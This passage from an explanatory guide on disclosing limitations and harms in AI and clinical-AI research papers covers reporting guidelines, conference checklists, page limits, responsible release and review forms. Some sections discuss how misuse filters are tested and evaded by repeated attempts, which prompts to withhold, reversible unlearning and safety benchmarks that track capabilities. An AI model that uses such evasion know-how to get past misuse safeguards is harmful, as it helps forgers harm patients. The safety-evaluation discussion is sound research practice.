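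Ko and colleagues checked only the AI-specific items, so their review doesn't show how many trials reported adverse events, which belong to the core CONSORT list. Martindale and colleagues did check the core list and describe the reporting of harms as suboptimal. More direct figures come from *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), a review of 11 studies of tools that advise family doctors and their patients:

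| What the study did | Studies out of 11 |
| --- | --- |
| Planned in advance to monitor adverse events | 2 |
| Reported on harms or unintended effects | 3 |
| Reported errors or malfunctions | 3 |
| Reported how often clinicians followed or overrode the advice | 0 |

The two studies that planned their monitoring relied mainly on patients' reports of side effects or on standard questionnaires. Patients can report symptoms such as headaches this way, but not a missed diagnosis they don't know about. The zero in the last row matters just as much, because without the measure in that row, readers can't tell whether clinicians catch the tool's errors or repeat them. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) recommends recording this measure from the start rather than waiting until a model has proved accurate.

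The three studies that reported on harms found no severe adverse events attributed to the AI. This is weak reassurance because small trials can easily miss rare harms, and half of the generative AI trials had 100 participants or fewer. If 50 people in a trial use the AI and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 6%, the upper 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three. A paper that reports no harms should also report this limit and explain how the team looked for them.

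Trials of other treatments also report harm poorly. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 133 trial reports published in six general medical journals in 2006 and 2007. Of these, 89% mentioned adverse events, though 27% gave no information about severe ones. AI studies in primary care seem to do much worse, but the comparison is weak because it sets 11 small studies against trials in leading journals.

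Researchers do sometimes have an excuse. Martindale and colleagues found it hard to say what would count as an error in AI-delivered counselling, beyond obvious nonsense. They suggest evaluating harmful effects instead, but accept that these may be difficult to detect. The surgery trial listed misunderstanding, anxiety and delay, which shows that a team can define such effects before it starts. Chatbot studies can do the same for individual answers. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026) put 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children to the chatbots, coded each answer as safe or unsafe, and looked for patterns among the unsafe ones. Under CHART, authors should report potentially harmful answers.

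### Are there too many guidelines?

A common complaint is that there are now so many guidelines that authors can't tell which to use. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) counted 27 for AI in healthcare from 2020 to 2025. The guidelines also overlap. The limitations items in TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI use nearly the same words, perhaps because some of the same people wrote them. Gary Collins led TRIPOD+AI and is also an author of TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI. A randomised trial of a chatbot could reasonably fall under CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART. One report in Ko and colleagues' review cites three guidelines for AI or LLM studies.

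Defenders reply that the guidelines serve different purposes, and *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), a guide to choosing between them, warns that they are not interchangeable. For example, a study of old scans has no adverse events to report, while a trial has to explain how it assigned patients to groups. New technology also creates gaps in the guidelines. Collins and colleagues did not consider LLMs when they developed TRIPOD+AI, and *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) argues that neither TRIPOD+AI nor CLAIM fully reflects how LLMs work.

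Guideline writers have also tried to make reporting easier. TRIPOD+AI covers both older statistical models and machine learning in one checklist, and Collins and colleagues tell authors to stop using the 2015 version. They let authors move details to supplementary files or point to a public protocol. Martindale and colleagues suggest that journals' submission systems could automatically give authors the right checklist once they tick a box for their type of study.

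Different types of study do need different lists, as the defenders say, but that doesn't justify 27. Of the 74 generative AI reports, 46 cited no guideline at all, so overlap isn't the main problem for most authors either. Some of those authors may have given up on choosing, and an automatic choice would help them. Ko and colleagues want an extension of CONSORT-AI for generative AI, but they note that two existing checklists, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN, already cover almost everything they found missing. Adding those items to CONSORT-AI would be better than publishing a separate list.

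The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI met 64% of its applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. They were better at describing how people handled the inputs and how others could get access to the AI. Ko and colleagues found no significant difference in the reporting of error analysis, though with only nine reports they could have missed one.

### Which journals enforce the guidelines

In May 2023, Martindale and colleagues checked the rules of the 52 journals that had published the 65 trials they studied. Only *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology* required CONSORT-AI, and *Ophthalmology Science* recommended it. The general CONSORT list was required by 28 journals, and 23, including some of the same journals, referred authors to the EQUATOR Network's catalogue, which includes CONSORT-AI. Journals may have changed their rules since then.

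Instructions to authors have little effect if nobody checks papers against them, so Collins and colleagues want editors to enforce TRIPOD+AI during submission and review. Authors would submit a completed checklist with a page or line number for every item, and reviewers would use it to find missing details.

Only two trials in the 2024 review came from journals that required CONSORT-AI, and both met every item, but two trials are too few to show that the requirement works. Trials in journals that required only the general CONSORT list met a median of 86% of the AI-specific items, against 79% in journals with no such rule. The general list doesn't contain those items, so the requirement can't easily explain the difference. Stricter journals probably have more careful editors or attract more careful authors.

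## How should a paper report possible misuse and harm to other people?

Medical reporting guidelines deal mainly with the patients in a study. The X-ray model could also harm people who were never in one, such as a patient at a clinic that buys the software years later. Conferences expect authors to consider these people too.

### Three cases of harm

The three cases that NeurIPS asks authors to consider are correct results, wrong results and misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental.

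Authors can easily overlook harm from correct results, because good test results don't reveal it. Suppose every draft the X-ray model writes is correct. The hospital may then decide it needs fewer radiologists and have none on duty at night. A child who arrives with chest pain would have to wait until morning for a report, because the model isn't meant for children.

Errors in the drafts would put some patients at more risk than others. The model did worse on the team's older scanner, so hospitals that can't afford new equipment would probably get more bad drafts and miss more of them.

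Forging reports is deliberate misuse, but accidental misuse may be more common. For example, a clinic with no radiologist might send the drafts straight to patients.

These categories depend on what the authors intended. An insurer might run the model on old scans to find customers with early signs of disease. The model would be working correctly, so this would count as misuse only if the paper had stated a different intended use. The paper should therefore state the intended use first.

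ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* covers the same three situations under the heading "dual use", but tells authors to look for benefits as well as harms in each. Authors should also consider everyone the work could affect, since some people may gain while others lose, and the work may exclude certain groups or put vulnerable ones at risk. With the X-ray model, radiologists save time and the hospital saves money, while patients bear most of the risk.

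The X-ray team could write:

> We intend the drafts for radiologists who also read the scan. If the model works well, hospitals may cut night staff, leaving nobody to read the scans it cannot handle. If it makes errors, they will probably affect patients at hospitals with older scanners more often. Clinics without a radiologist might send out drafts unread, and somebody could use the model to forge reports.

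Authors can discuss possible misuse and harm anywhere in a NeurIPS paper, including the supplementary material, and don't need a separate section for it. Discussion in the main text counts towards the page limit. The conference rejects work whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, even if the paper discloses the possible harm.

### The direct path test

Almost any research could eventually contribute to some harm, so NeurIPS tells authors to point out a negative application if they see a "direct path" to it. A paper that improves image generators might mention that people could use them to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) for disinformation. A paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster.

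A "direct" link to misuse has to be specific to that misuse, not just short. A better image generator helps with fake images in particular, while a new optimisation algorithm helps with every kind of model, even though somebody could use it to train a deepfake generator on the day it comes out.

Suppose a team makes a common type of image generator 20 times faster and tests the method only on photographs of faces. The team should mention deepfakes, because the paper demonstrates the ability a forger needs and anyone can add the method to an existing face generator. This applies even if the team could call the method general because it also works for sound and molecules. If the team had tested only on molecules, it should have considered toxic ones instead.

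*Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) answers the question on social effects with "not applicable", on the grounds that the work has no societal impact. Deliberate misuse is hard to imagine, but people could get hurt if planners relied on such a method to prepare for floods and it understated the worst ones. "Not applicable" may still be defensible if the method is far from practical use. But the conference wants authors who choose that answer to explain why, and this justification only repeats the answer.

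*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) is much more specific. It includes tests of whether models can be convinced of wrong answers, and it warns that people could misread the scores as a ranking of which models are easiest to mislead. It also restricts access to some of its materials.

The direct path test misses indirect effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that failures in complex systems have many contributing causes, such as competitive pressure and a poor safety culture, and that demanding a direct link leaves these out. Their subject is how safety research reduces risk, but the argument applies equally to research that increases it. For example, a better optimisation algorithm might speed up the whole field, but if every paper on optimisation mentioned this, readers would soon skip the passage. The test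 is a sensible limit for a single paper, and indirect effects are easier to study across many papers.

### Safeguards and responsible release

Authors who identify a harm can also report what they did about it. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Measure | What the X-ray team could do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated release | Give access only to hospitals and researchers who prove their identity | A leaked copy is beyond the team's control |
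| Licence with use limits | Forbid use without a radiologist | Somebody has to notice violations and act on them |
| Monitoring | Log requests and close accounts that ask for false findings | The team can't monitor copies that run elsewhere |
| Advance notice | Tell the owner of a vulnerable system before publishing | The owner may be slow to fix it |

The team would need the last measure if it found a prompt that made its base model, built by another company, reveal private text. NeurIPS expects authors to follow the owner's disclosure procedure in such cases. The paper could then report when the team told the company and whether the company fixed the problem.

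Licences also have to comply with the terms on which authors got their data. Under ACL Rolling Review's guidance, a model built from data available only for research should remain a research prototype. If the hospital shared its reports on those terms, the team can't sell the model to other hospitals.

Most safeguards are easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents a test of hazardous knowledge in language models and a method for making them "unlearn" it. The paper states that the protection is for models that users reach through a company's servers, because malicious users could trivially restore the knowledge in a downloaded model. Reporting this limitation helps developers know when not to rely on the method.

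Sometimes a plain warning is the most useful measure. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that carries out research and writes papers, and recommends against using it to prepare real conference submissions.

### Evidence that a safeguard works

Naming a safeguard doesn't show that it works. Even expert ratings are limited evidence, because they record what experts expect rather than measured results. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), for example, experts rated the likely effectiveness of 37 measures, including staged release, outside audits and rewards for reporting flaws.

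Suppose the X-ray team offers its model online with a filter that blocks requests for false findings. Testers make 300 attempts to forge a report, and the filter stops 291, or 97%. That sounds reassuring, but a forger can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.97^k$$

The chance that at least one request gets past the filter is 26% for ten attempts and 78% for fifty. If the team closes an account after its third blocked request, the chance falls to about 9% per account. Monitoring and the identity check that stops a forger from opening another account therefore matter as much as the filter.

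Forgers learn from each refusal, so their attempts aren't independent. Readers therefore need to know who the testers were, how long they had and whether they knew how the filter worked. The paper should also report how many genuine requests the filter blocked, because hospitals may switch off a filter that blocks too many.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to turn such tests into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the example, the developer of a hypothetical AI assistant sets a numerical limit on expected harm and argues that the safeguards keep the risk below it. The argument has to rest on safeguards because the assistant is capable of helping with serious harm.

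The X-ray team could do a small version of this by estimating that if 20 people a year try to forge reports, with one account each, about two will succeed. The 20 is a guess, and the team should say so, but readers can replace it with their own number.

Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that a model will be safe in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmark developers acknowledge this and distinguish a model's score from the safety of the whole system, which also depends on its users and other safeguards.

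### A risk sheet for catastrophic harm

Conference checklists cover catastrophes only briefly. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose an optional sheet for safety papers, with 15 questions about existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Seven need written answers and eight are boxes to tick.

The first eight questions cover long-term impact. Authors explain which hazards their work reduces, directly or indirectly, and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a large loss of life. They also tick boxes for weaknesses, such as results that rest on strong assumptions or methods that depend on human reliability.

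The next six questions are about whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, such as reasoning or accuracy on ordinary tasks. More capable models may avoid some accidents, but they can also do more damage if misused. A method that raises a safety score by making the model more capable may therefore not reduce overall risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities. In one question, authors are asked to name a way their own work could speed up capabilities or bring catastrophe closer. The last question is for anything else they want to add.

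Their worked examples include a sheet for a set of text games that test whether AI agents behave morally. According to the sheet, the researchers helped capabilities research by modifying a popular software library to generate text faster, but the effect was small because similar tools already existed.

One objection to the aim itself is that researchers need more capable models to study certain safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities. By contrast, *The Expertise Problem* (2022) argues in its own sheet that better learning from human feedback would help with tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research, but concedes that the same progress could hasten existential risk.

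Written answers about capabilities may also be wrong. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general ability. They combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into one score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by that score.

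For chat models, the correlation was 79% for MT-Bench and 62% for Chatbot Arena, two common measures of how well models satisfy human preferences. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have this problem, so they recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation. The correlation alone doesn't establish that a benchmark is good or that working on it speeds up capabilities.

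A few papers from 2022 to 2024 include a completed sheet, among them *The WMDP Benchmark* and *Representation Engineering* (2023), both of which Hendrycks co-authored. The organisers of the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022 encouraged this kind of analysis by offering $50,000 in prizes to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. The sheet is not part of the NeurIPS or ACL Rolling Review checklist.

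Papers differ in how much they tell readers about possible harm. *Representation Engineering*, which presents ways to inspect and steer a model's internal workings, warns that its success could make people less worried about deceptive AI and so intensify competition between developers. By contrast, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that better forecasts improve institutions' decisions, which lowers the risk of conflict and therefore of AI weapons. Researchers could link almost any project to safety through a chain of steps like this, but writing out the steps lets critics challenge each one, which they can't do with a general claim to be doing safety research.

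### How much to publish

A detailed description of a misuse warns people who could prevent it, but may also help someone carry it out. In the best-known example, from 2022, researchers at an AI drug-discovery company and outside co-authors described what happened when they made the software look for harmful compounds. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that a thought experiment turned into a computational proof. Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, told Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work was no different from what the company had done before.

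Other companies with similar software may never have considered the danger, which is a good reason to publish the warning. King's College London, where one of the co-authors works, calls the paper a "wake-up call" for the field. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, considers the fear unreasonable and points out that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. If he is right, publishing the warning gave little help to attackers, but the warning was also less urgent.

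The disagreement is partly about how much new help a publication gives. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark that grades AI models' answers to dangerous scientific questions, separates two properties of an answer, given how severe the hazard is. One is whether somebody could act on it. The other is "net-new risk", or whether it contains anything that a motivated person couldn't readily find in textbooks, search engines or other AI systems. Authors can apply the same test to passages in their own papers:

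| Passage in the X-ray paper | Could a forger act on it? | Is it new? | Sensible choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody could forge reports | No | No | Publish |
| Nine of 300 attempts passed the filter | No | Yes | Publish |
| A general description of well-known tricks | Yes | No | Usually publish |
| The exact prompts that passed | Yes | Yes | Withhold until fixed |

The third choice has exceptions, because public facts can become more dangerous when somebody collects them in one place. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges in its risk sheet that its questions could serve as a roadmap for misuse. The team removed sensitive information before releasing the questions.

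Researchers disagree about how much to disclose. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports in its sheet that its authors deliberately removed all ideas for improving AI capabilities. A 2025 paper on the risks of downloadable models, summarised on FAR.AI's page *Dan Hendrycks*, instead argues that progress requires openness about research methods and evaluations as well as models. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) fall between these positions. Under them, companies should publish their accounts of how each harm could happen, with dangerous details removed, along with their methods, the scenarios they considered and the experts involved.

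For most papers, it seems best to report the risk but withhold some details. However, withholding details can also hide weak evidence, as METR's reviewers found with Anthropic's risk report. Authors should therefore say what kind of information they withheld and why, and let an independent expert check it. They shouldn't withhold the existence or size of the risk.

### Can researchers foresee social effects?

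Machine-learning researchers train in mathematics and programming, and many have no particular skill at predicting how society will use their work. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) gives some support to this concern, finding that authors often failed to engage with the ethical implications of their work. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that intuition can fail even on a technical question, such as which safety benchmarks track general ability.

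NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) acknowledge that thinking about ethics is still fairly new to many authors and that the line between ethical and unethical work is sometimes unclear. They therefore emphasise transparency, so that papers raise possible problems for the whole community to discuss. On this view, disclosing a possible problem can be useful even if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

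The objection is strongest against predictions about distant effects or exact probabilities. Much of what readers need is closer to the authors' expertise. The X-ray team can't predict how many hospitals will cut night staff, but it knows that it never tested the model on children. It can also ask radiologists who work nights what would happen to children if nobody were on duty.

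## What do the main AI conferences require?

In 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers require computer-science papers to discuss the negative effects of the work as well as its benefits. Two years later, NeurIPS began requiring papers to discuss effects on society, and other large conferences have since adopted their own rules. These rules differ considerably, and some give authors a reason to disclose less.

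### From a broader impact statement to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement in its own section, which did not count towards the eight-page limit. It introduced ethics review in the same year. It had added a checklist on reproducibility (whether other researchers can repeat the work) in 2019.

The compulsory statement lasted one year. The next conference's chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, replaced it with a checklist and explained why in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021). They had read a survey of the 2020 authors, followed a workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over where in the paper to discuss it. The chairs also wanted authors to consider these matters early, so they put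 the checklist in the paper template.

Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the 2020 statements as part of a huge step forward and don't criticise them. Their announcement is therefore good evidence of what authors wanted, but not of whether the statements were informative.

The old statement had been about effects on society, while the new checklist also asked all authors whether they had described the limitations of their work. Four of the 16 questions in the current version are directly about limitations and side effects: whether the claims match the results, whether the paper discusses its limitations, whether it discusses harm to society, and whether a risky model has safeguards. Most of the others are about reproducibility, licences and research with human participants.

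NeurIPS has also tightened the rules since 2021:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where authors discuss effects on society | Separate section | Anywhere in the paper | Anywhere in the paper |
| Does that discussion count towards the page limit? | No | Yes | Yes, in the main text |
| Page limit at submission | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Checklist in the published paper | No such checklist yet | Encouraged | Required |

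The ninth page was meant to make room for discussing effects on society. Beygelzimer and colleagues encouraged authors to give that discussion priority, but authors could fill the page with results instead.

### Limitations sections in language research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) adopted the idea within months. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced a compulsory checklist called Responsible NLP Research. The review service had previously pointed authors to separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility, but completing them was optional, and authors did not upload them.

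The chairs of the 2022 NAACL conference, the North American meeting in natural language processing, helped write the new checklist and explain their reasons in NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. Earlier chairs had told them that reviewers needed to flag ethical problems sooner and more consistently, because ethics review was an afterthought to the technical review. The 2022 chairs based their questions largely on the NeurIPS checklist, which drew on older NAACL ethics questions.

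Two of the largest NLP conferences then went further than NeurIPS. EMNLP in 2022 and ACL in 2023 required every paper to have a section called "Limitations". ACL Rolling Review, where the section had been optional, made it compulsory for every paper from the December 2023 cycle.

ARR has made the checklist stricter too. Authors used to complete it as a separate PDF, but since February 2024 it has been part of the submission form. Since December 2024, ARR has been able to desk-reject a paper whose authors filled in the checklist badly, for example by answering "yes" to every question, even those that don't apply to the paper.

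Most recently, ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would include their completed checklists, starting with EMNLP 2025 and continuing at later conferences in the group. ARR wanted other researchers to see the answers, and hoped that authors would take more care if they knew the answers would be published. The announcement calls this a new requirement, but ARR's call for papers still says that ACL 2025 will "resume" publishing checklists, so the practice was probably not entirely new.

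### The rules in force

The comparison also includes four other venues. ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) is a general machine-learning conference like NeurIPS and ICLR. AAAI covers all of AI, and CVPR is a leading conference on computer vision. TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) is a journal that assigns papers to editors throughout the year. The table lists the main disclosures that each venue requires or expects.

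| Venue | Disclosure | Uses page space? | Who sees it during review | Published? | Penalty for omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist, including questions on limitations and harm | Checklist no, limitations in the paper yes | Reviewers, chairs and ethics reviewers | Yes, with the paper | Desk rejection if the checklist is missing |
| ICML 2026 | Impact statement | No | Reviewers and chairs | Yes, in the paper | Rejection without review, under a general rule on breaches |
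| ICLR 2027 | Statement on the use of AI | No | Reviewers, chairs and the public | Yes, even if the paper is rejected | None specified |
| ACL Rolling Review 2026 | Limitations section and checklist | No | Reviewers and chairs | Yes, if the paper is accepted | Desk rejection |
| AAAI 2027 | Reproducibility checklist | No | Reviewers | Not specified | None specified |
| CVPR 2026 | Discussion of harm, if significant | Yes, in the main text | Reviewers and chairs | Yes, in the paper | None specified |
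| TMLR | Impact statement, if there is a significant risk of harm | No fixed page limit | Reviewers, editors and the public | Yes, in the paper | Reviewers can ask for one |

None of the seven requires every paper to discuss both its limitations and its side effects. ARR comes closest, because authors must write a limitations section and answer a checklist question about risks, but they can answer "no" if they give a reason. NeurIPS asks about both and normally accepts "no" for either.

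AAAI and ICLR do not require authors to report limitations or side effects. ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to one page for papers that raise ethical questions, and tells other authors that they don't need one. AAAI treats ethical statements as optional. For the 2026 conference, AAAI had authors append a reproducibility checklist to the paper, on pages that did not count towards the limit. This year, authors upload it separately.

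CVPR's suggested practices for 2025 give nearly the same advice on limitations as NeurIPS, but following it is optional. CVPR introduced a compulsory form for 2026, but it covers the computing power used for a paper, and neither reviewers nor area chairs see it.

ICLR requires only one statement, about how authors used AI. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with tasks such as generating data, proving mathematical claims, implementing methods or interpreting results. For drafting text or editing code, disclosure is only recommended. If the X-ray team had an AI agent write its analysis program, the team would have to disclose that at ICLR, because the agent implemented part of the method. ACL Rolling Review also requires authors to disclose AI help with coding, in its checklist. NeurIPS exempts "basic code assistance", so the same team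 might decide it had nothing to declare.

A statement about AI use can reveal a limitation, such as results that nobody checked by hand. ICLR's sample text includes a sentence on how the authors verified the AI's work, which is probably the most useful part for a reader.

### What "not applicable" means at NeurIPS

NeurIPS authors can give three answers to the question about limitations, and NeurIPS defines two of them in an unusual way:

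| Answer | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Yes | The paper discusses its limitations, in a section that the authors should name |
| No | The paper has limitations but does not discuss them |
| Not applicable | The paper has no limitations |

Almost no paper can truthfully claim the third, since even a mathematical proof has assumptions.

In the NeurIPS checklist's question about limitations, "n/a" means that the paper has none, but the checklist's general instructions say it means that a question doesn't apply to the paper or that the information isn't available. A theorist who reads only the general instructions might choose "n/a" because the paper contains no experiments. NeurIPS publishes the answer with the paper, and readers who know the question's own definition will take it as a claim to have no limitations.

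Authors who ran out of space should answer "no" and explain why. NeurIPS states that "no" is not generally a reason for rejection. It also warns authors that it may be worse if reviewers find limitations that the paper omits.

In its call for papers, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) requires a separate section titled "Limitations", and it desk-rejects papers without one. However, ARR also tells authors in its checklist guidance that information about limitations "could be part of the conclusion". That guidance probably dates from before December 2023, when the section was still optional, so authors should follow the call for papers.

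NeurIPS encourages a separate limitations section but does not require one. Authors may instead mention each limitation next to the result it affects. This can be better for someone who reads only one table, but it makes a missing limitation harder to notice.

### How page limits affect disclosure

Suppose the X-ray team needs two thirds of a page for its limitations. The cost depends on where it submits the paper:

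| Venue | Content pages at submission | Share of the space used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | 9 | 7% |
| ICML | 8 | 8% |
| ICLR | 9 | 7% |
| CVPR | 8 | 8% |
| AAAI | 7 | 10% |
| ARR, long paper | 8 | 0% |
| ARR, short paper | 4 | 0% |

At NeurIPS, those two thirds of a page could instead hold a table of results for each scanner, or a comparison with another model that a reviewer is likely to ask for. NeurIPS states for its evaluations and datasets track that limitations are part of the main content and must fit within the nine pages. At ARR, limitations don't count toward the page limit, so cutting one frees no space. The difference is largest for short papers, where two thirds of a page would take up a sixth of the limit if it counted.

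The penalties make the problem worse. ICML automatically rejects any paper whose main text runs over eight pages, and ICLR and CVPR also reject papers over their own limits. None of the three specifies a penalty for leaving out limitations. An author who is ten lines over the limit just before the deadline therefore risks rejection by keeping a paragraph on limitations, but at most a reviewer's complaint by deleting it.

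ARR's arrangement seems better to me than rejecting papers for their length while leaving limitations optional, though some authors will keep the limitations paragraph even when it is optional. A page limit also forces authors to choose the limitations that matter, whereas unlimited space lets them hide a serious one among ten trivial ones.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) bans new results in the limitations section, which stops authors from using the section to get around the page limit. ARR lists such results among the common abuses for which it desk-rejects papers.

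The ban does separate a limitation from the test of it. At ARR, the X-ray team's check for missing findings in 100 accepted drafts belongs in the eight pages, and the team can then refer to it under "Limitations", which does not count toward the page limit. If the eight pages are full, the team may leave out the check and write only that some accepted drafts could be incomplete, which is a weaker disclosure.

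Some venues have different rules for side effects than for limitations. In its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS lets authors move the discussion of broader impact to an appendix, which doesn't count toward the page limit but which reviewers don't have to read. The main-track handbook is less clear, because it allows the discussion in the supplementary material "if appropriate" but adds that it may not exceed the page limit. At ARR, an ethics section at the end of the paper doesn't count toward the page limit. At AAAI, an optional ethical statement has to fit into the seven content pages, so it takes space from results in what is already the shortest of the full-length papers.

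NeurIPS and ICML allow one more page after acceptance. The X-ray team could use it to restore the limitations it had cut. That would help a hospital manager, but the reviewers would already have judged the paper without them.

Authors also move papers between venues, since most submissions to the large conferences are rejected. If NeurIPS rejects the X-ray paper and the team tries ICML, it has to cut a page from the main text and add an impact statement at the end. The team may be tempted to cut the limitations section, since ICML's call does not require one. If the team moved to ARR instead, it would have to gather its limitations in one section and would get the space to do so.

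### Statements for everyone or only for risky work

ICML requires an impact statement in a separate section outside the page limit, much as NeurIPS did until 2021, and refers authors to a guide written for NeurIPS 2020. But ICML also supplies a stock text for papers whose effects are no different from those of machine learning in general. In that text, authors acknowledge that their work could have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

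Authors may copy the text word for word, so those with a general method don't have to invent a remote harm. But readers can't tell whether an author thought about harm and found nothing specific or pasted the text without thinking. ICML warns authors that the text will still be there if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. The X-ray team couldn't honestly use the text, because a missed collapsed lung is a specific and foreseeable harm.

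TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* require a statement only from authors whose work carries a significant risk of harm, so other authors don't need to add a stock text. The statement should cover possible benefits, harms and ways to reduce the harms, and avoid excessive speculation. CVPR has a similar condition, but extends it to work that reviewers could perceive as harmful, even if the authors disagree.

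TMLR's conditional rule depends on authors recognising the risk in their own work, and they have some reason not to. TMLR partly addresses this with a field on its review form where reviewers can explain why a paper needs a statement or a better one. ICML's rule at least requires every author to decide whether to use the stock text. I expect TMLR's rule to produce fewer empty statements but more missing ones than ICML's.

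TMLR's rules also make it safer for authors to disclose limitations. Its editors should accept a paper if the evidence supports the claims and some readers would be interested, even if the contribution is modest. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* adds that authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by reducing their claims. The X-ray team could therefore limit its claim to one hospital and still be accepted. A conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions may well prefer a rival paper with a broader claim.

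### What the public can check afterwards

A reader who wants to know whether authors disclosed a limitation willingly, or only after a reviewer found it, needs the original submission and the reviews. The venues differ widely in what they release:

| Venue | Reviews of accepted papers | Original submission | Rejected papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | Public | No general rule | Public if the authors agree |
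| ICML | Public | Public since 2026 | Public if the authors agree |
| ICLR | Public | Public | Public |
| CVPR | Never public | Not public | Not public |
| TMLR | Public | Public | Public |

ICML started publishing original submissions this year to improve accountability. If the X-ray team had first claimed that its model was ready for hospitals, then narrowed the claim after a reviewer objected, anyone could compare the two versions. At CVPR, nobody outside the review would know about the change. ARR also keeps its reviews closed, so the published checklist is one of the few parts of the process that readers can see.

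Venues also differ on whether authors can correct an omission before the decision. ICLR lets them upload revised papers during the public discussion, when the page limit rises from nine to ten. It automatically compares the revised paper with the original so reviewers can see each change. TMLR also allows revisions during the discussion, but NeurIPS and ICML don't. ICML authors can ignore reviewers' suggestions in the final version, although readers can now see that they did.

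Making rejected papers public could also discourage candour. ICLR reveals the authors' names on rejected and withdrawn papers, and authors can't delete the papers. A frank list of weaknesses then stays online next to the rejection, where a future employer or a reviewer at the next conference may find it. TMLR also keeps rejected papers public but lets the authors remain anonymous, which seems a better compromise for junior researchers.

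AAAI instructs reviewers assessing reproducibility not to count a promise to release code or data after acceptance as evidence, and to assume that the material will never appear. Authors also often promise to deal with a limitation in the final version, but none of the seven venues has an equivalent rule for those promises.

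## How do reviewers check the disclosures, and do they punish candour?

The X-ray team has decided what to disclose, and its paper now goes to reviewers. How a disclosure affects the paper's chances of acceptance depends on the review form and how the reviewers use it.

### The NeurIPS review form

A NeurIPS reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer then asks the authors a few questions, ideally explaining which answers would raise or lower the score.

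Next, the reviewer judges whether the authors have adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work. The reviewer can answer with just "yes", but must suggest improvements if the answer is no. NeurIPS also encourages reviewers to look for critical points the authors missed.

This question has no score attached. NeurIPS tells reviewers that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for openness about limitations and possible harm, but doesn't say which score should reflect this. The most likely one is the quality rating, since honesty about weaknesses is one of several criteria for it. The overall score, which runs from 1 to 6, is a clearer place for a punishment, because the descriptions of both borderline scores, 3 and 4, give "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject. If the X-ray team writes that it tested at only one hospital, a reviewer could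 cite that as limited evaluation.

The criteria for the overall score are more definite about ethics. A paper that gets a 5 or 6 should have no unaddressed ethical considerations. The examples for a 2 include incompletely addressed ethical considerations, and those for a 1 include unaddressed ones. The descriptions of 3 and 4 don't mention ethics.

Finally, the reviewer decides whether to flag the paper. The options are no concern or a very minor one, a clear major concern that needs no expert opinion, and eight kinds of major concern for an ethics reviewer to examine:

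- improper research involving human subjects
- data privacy, copyright and consent
- data quality and representativeness
- safety and security
- discrimination, bias and unfairness
- deception and harassment
- environmental impact
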